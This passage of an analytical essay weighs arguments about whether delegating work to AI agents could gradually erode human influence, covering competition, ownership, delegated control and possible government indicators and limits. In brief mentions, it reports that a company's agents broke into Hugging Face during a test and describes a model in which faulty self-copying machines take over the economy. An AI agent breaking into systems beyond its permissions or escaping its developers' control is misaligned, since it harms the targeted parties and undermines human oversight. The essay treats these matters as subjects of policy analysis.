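EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that the paper gives no probability or timetable. The paper's conclusion also depends on all three steps being right. If each had a 70% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 34% chance, which would still be an enormous risk.

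### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people in the scenario put up no meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes matters worse. In reality, people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect agents to take their jobs could strike or vote for a ban long before the agents are good enough. Jedlička therefore thinks the largest disruptions might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the AI itself arrives.

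People have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them, which supports the general point. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect it to be difficult because the companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to weaken it. Timing may matter most. Strikes and votes have the most force while employers and governments still need people, so early resistance has a much better chance than resistance that begins only after the harm is clear. Some resistance has already begun. For example, California sued OpenAI about four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

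### Three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ in how much people still do.

In one scenario, AI stops improving, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, or because good judgment doesn't come from training larger models. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. Even in this scenario, it expects major changes as today's models spread, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

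In another scenario, agents do much of AI development while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading this way.

The most extreme future is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Computing power would then determine how fast AI improves, and people would mostly check the results. Anthropic finds it hard to predict what the economy would look like if human labor stopped being competitive. Even this future wouldn't change everything at once, because AI can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, and it can't make an election come sooner.

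Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that its products will transform the economy, and its forecast extrapolates from trends that cover only a few years. But its account of its own position supports the claim about competition. Anthropic thinks slower AI development would probably be good for the world, but that one company pausing alone would do little except change who is in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. If this is sincere, competition is already making at least one company move faster than it would like.

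### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them each happen at their own speed. They expect people and organizations to mostly keep control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI.

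Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides adoption further. Employees first have to learn to use a product well, and then organizations and laws may have to change, which is slower and less certain. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Agents may also speed up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. In law, competition can cancel out the gain, because neither client is better off if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions.

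Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access to AI with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. In surveys of US doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate today's agents, and adoption has been much faster since, at least in software. But the surveys of ordinary businesses still fit a slow handover better than a sudden one.

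Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would change their view. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, such as the permissions people give it and the laws that apply to its use, and a better design doesn't remove them. They acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated the exception in a 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect future jobs to be radically different.

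*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may be gradual, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they meant that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

The reply is right that a slow change can still be a new kind of change. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is gradual too, and a handover that took 40 years could still leave people with little influence. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that people will have time to respond, but weak evidence about where the process ends. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think people can keep control and want them to choose to.

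### Does competition punish a firm that keeps people in charge?

The answer depends on what those people do, because competition can ruin a firm whose people approve each action while hardly affecting one whose people only set goals and limits. In Microsoft's simulated market, most customers' agents took the first offer they received, so a restaurant that waited for its owner to approve every offer would have lost nearly all its orders. But the owner could set the prices in the morning and let an agent answer customers all day, losing almost no time and still deciding what the restaurant charges.

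Keeping people also costs money, and a small cost can add up. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. One lets agents run everything and grows by 10% a year. The other pays for human managers and grows by 8%. The firm with human managers still has 41% of the pair's combined business after 20 years, but only 14% after a century. It keeps getting richer while its share of the economy shrinks, which is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

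The example assumes that the managers contribute nothing. At the moment, a firm that removed them would more often lose out to its competitors. Andon Labs' agent-run shop in San Francisco has lost money, and none of the work that Epoch AI's agents did in October was good enough for Epoch to accept without changes. People would become a pure cost only if agents made better decisions than they do, even about what the firm should do.

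Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that agents will get far ahead of people in every kind of judgment. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what determines the result is unpredictable. If the same is true of business strategy, a firm could keep human strategists at little disadvantage. Otherwise, it will eventually face pressure to hand even its top-level decisions to agents.

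Competition also depends on who bears the damage from mistakes, since a firm can undercut careful rivals by skipping its checks only if others bear most of that damage. Governments can therefore change what competition rewards by changing who bears it, provided they are still able and willing to.

### Does owning a firm mean controlling it?

Even if agents do all the work, people can still own the companies and buy the products. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion worth of goods a year with no human labor. Nobody earns wages, so the whole $100 billion goes to the owners of companies, land and computers. If those owners are people, their spending still determines what the agents make, so some people would still be in control. But most people own little, and they would have little say unless the government taxed the owners and shared out the money.

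Much of this spending may pass through agents. Hadfield and Koh explain that shopping agents' mistakes matter little to the economy as a whole if the market is large and the mistakes are random and independent. One agent buys too much coffee, another buys too little, and the price still reflects how much people want. But if many agents favor the same marketplace, or somebody manipulates them, their mistakes add up. Prices can then stop reflecting what people want, and companies will respond to those prices.

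Hadfield and Koh also discuss a more extreme model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023), in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some faulty machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't always tell them from good ones. In every stable outcome, the faulty machines take over, the whole economy consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

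A small defect could spread as the machines copy themselves. If 1% of the machines are faulty and multiply 20% faster than the others in each round of copying, they make up half of all machines after about 25 rounds and 99% after 50. However, owners would probably notice when the machines stopped delivering goods. The danger is greater if the agents have a plausible excuse, such as a claim that investing everything now will bring much higher profits later. Managers already tell shareholders this, and sometimes it is true.

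Historical examples suggest that ownership may not be enough to keep people in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud adds that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

The aristocrats mostly kept control of their land, but they fell behind because the new wealth came from factories that other people owned. Someone with shares in every large company, including the AI developers, would avoid that mistake. The kings are a better warning because they needed ministers to run the country and parliaments to raise money, and over time the people who did the governing also came to make the decisions. An owner who needs agents to run a company and explain what it is doing is in a similar position.

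An owner who can't follow an agent's decisions can still see whether her dividend has arrived and whether she can buy what she wants with it. That gives her real control over results she can observe, just as a diner can reject a bad meal without knowing how to cook. She has much less protection against slow or hidden harm, such as the draining of a region's groundwater by a company that reports record profits.

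### What happens when people delegate the control too?

Agents can also control other agents, a job that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do more and more. Claude Code's classifier has already replaced most human approvals, and agents review much of the code that other agents write.

But besides approving actions, control includes deciding what an agent may access, writing the rules that a classifier enforces, testing the classifier, and switching it off if it fails. People at Anthropic wrote auto mode's rules, and users can add their own. People still made most of the planning decisions in the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied. So people can hand over routine control while keeping the final authority.

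People also don't have to be better than the classifier to test it. They can plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many it misses. But they can only plant dangers they have thought of, and they will think of fewer if they stop understanding the work.

The view that human work becomes control is weaker as a prediction about jobs. In the future that Anthropic considers likely, 100 people can do the work of 10,000. For all 10,000 to keep jobs supervising agents, the economy would need 100 times as much of whatever they produce. There may be that much demand for software, but hardly anyone needs 100 times as many tax returns. People could therefore remain in control of the agents even if very few had jobs supervising them. Those few would have a lot of influence because they could stop everything by striking, but most people would lose the influence that comes from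 being needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people can control AI without first making its goals match their own, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim that control isn't hard, since a leading AI company lost control of its agents during its own test. Better ordinary security might have stopped the agents, but then the difficulty is getting competing companies to take enough care, which relates to Kulveit and colleagues' concern.

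### What could governments measure and limit?

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that could show whether people are losing influence.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; spending by unsupervised agents | A manager may sign a decision that an agent effectively made |
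| Culture | The share of popular content that AI mainly creates; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | People and AI often create content together |
| Government | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces | Laws can become more complex for other reasons |

Spending by unsupervised agents may be the easiest to measure because payment systems record it, but the raw total can mislead. Most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined moved between linked wallets or stayed within the group that sent them.

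Good wages could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Faster machines can make people more valuable while some essential tasks still need them, but this stops once too few such tasks remain. A government that waited for wages to fall might therefore act too late. Nobody yet knows what level of any indicator would mean that people were close to losing their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave the question open.

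Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their ranking of AI agents into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. It would measure what agents can do, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to measure what people have handed over to AI.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, recommend that governments "improve resilience, promote diffusion", which means preparing society to absorb shocks while helping AI to spread. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could slow the handover in some places by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting agents' autonomy in certain fields, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize human work. The law already prevents agents from owning anything, but a person can own a company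 on paper while an agent runs it.

Every such limit gives up some of the benefits of AI, and the more it costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A company may not think it worth the risk to break a rule that costs it 1% of its profits, but it might if the rule costs 30%. Countries that adopt limits could also fall behind countries that don't. A large market can reduce this problem by applying its rules to every company that sells there, as the EU often does, so that careful companies don't lose customers in that market to careless ones. But this can't stop a country with looser rules from growing faster and gaining more military power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

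They also want to strengthen people's influence directly, for example with faster democratic processes and AI delegates that can argue for people's interests and keep up with other agents. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell a clinic owner which clause would affect her. But she would have to trust a system whose work she can't easily judge. In Anthropic's office market, people with a weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals no less fair.
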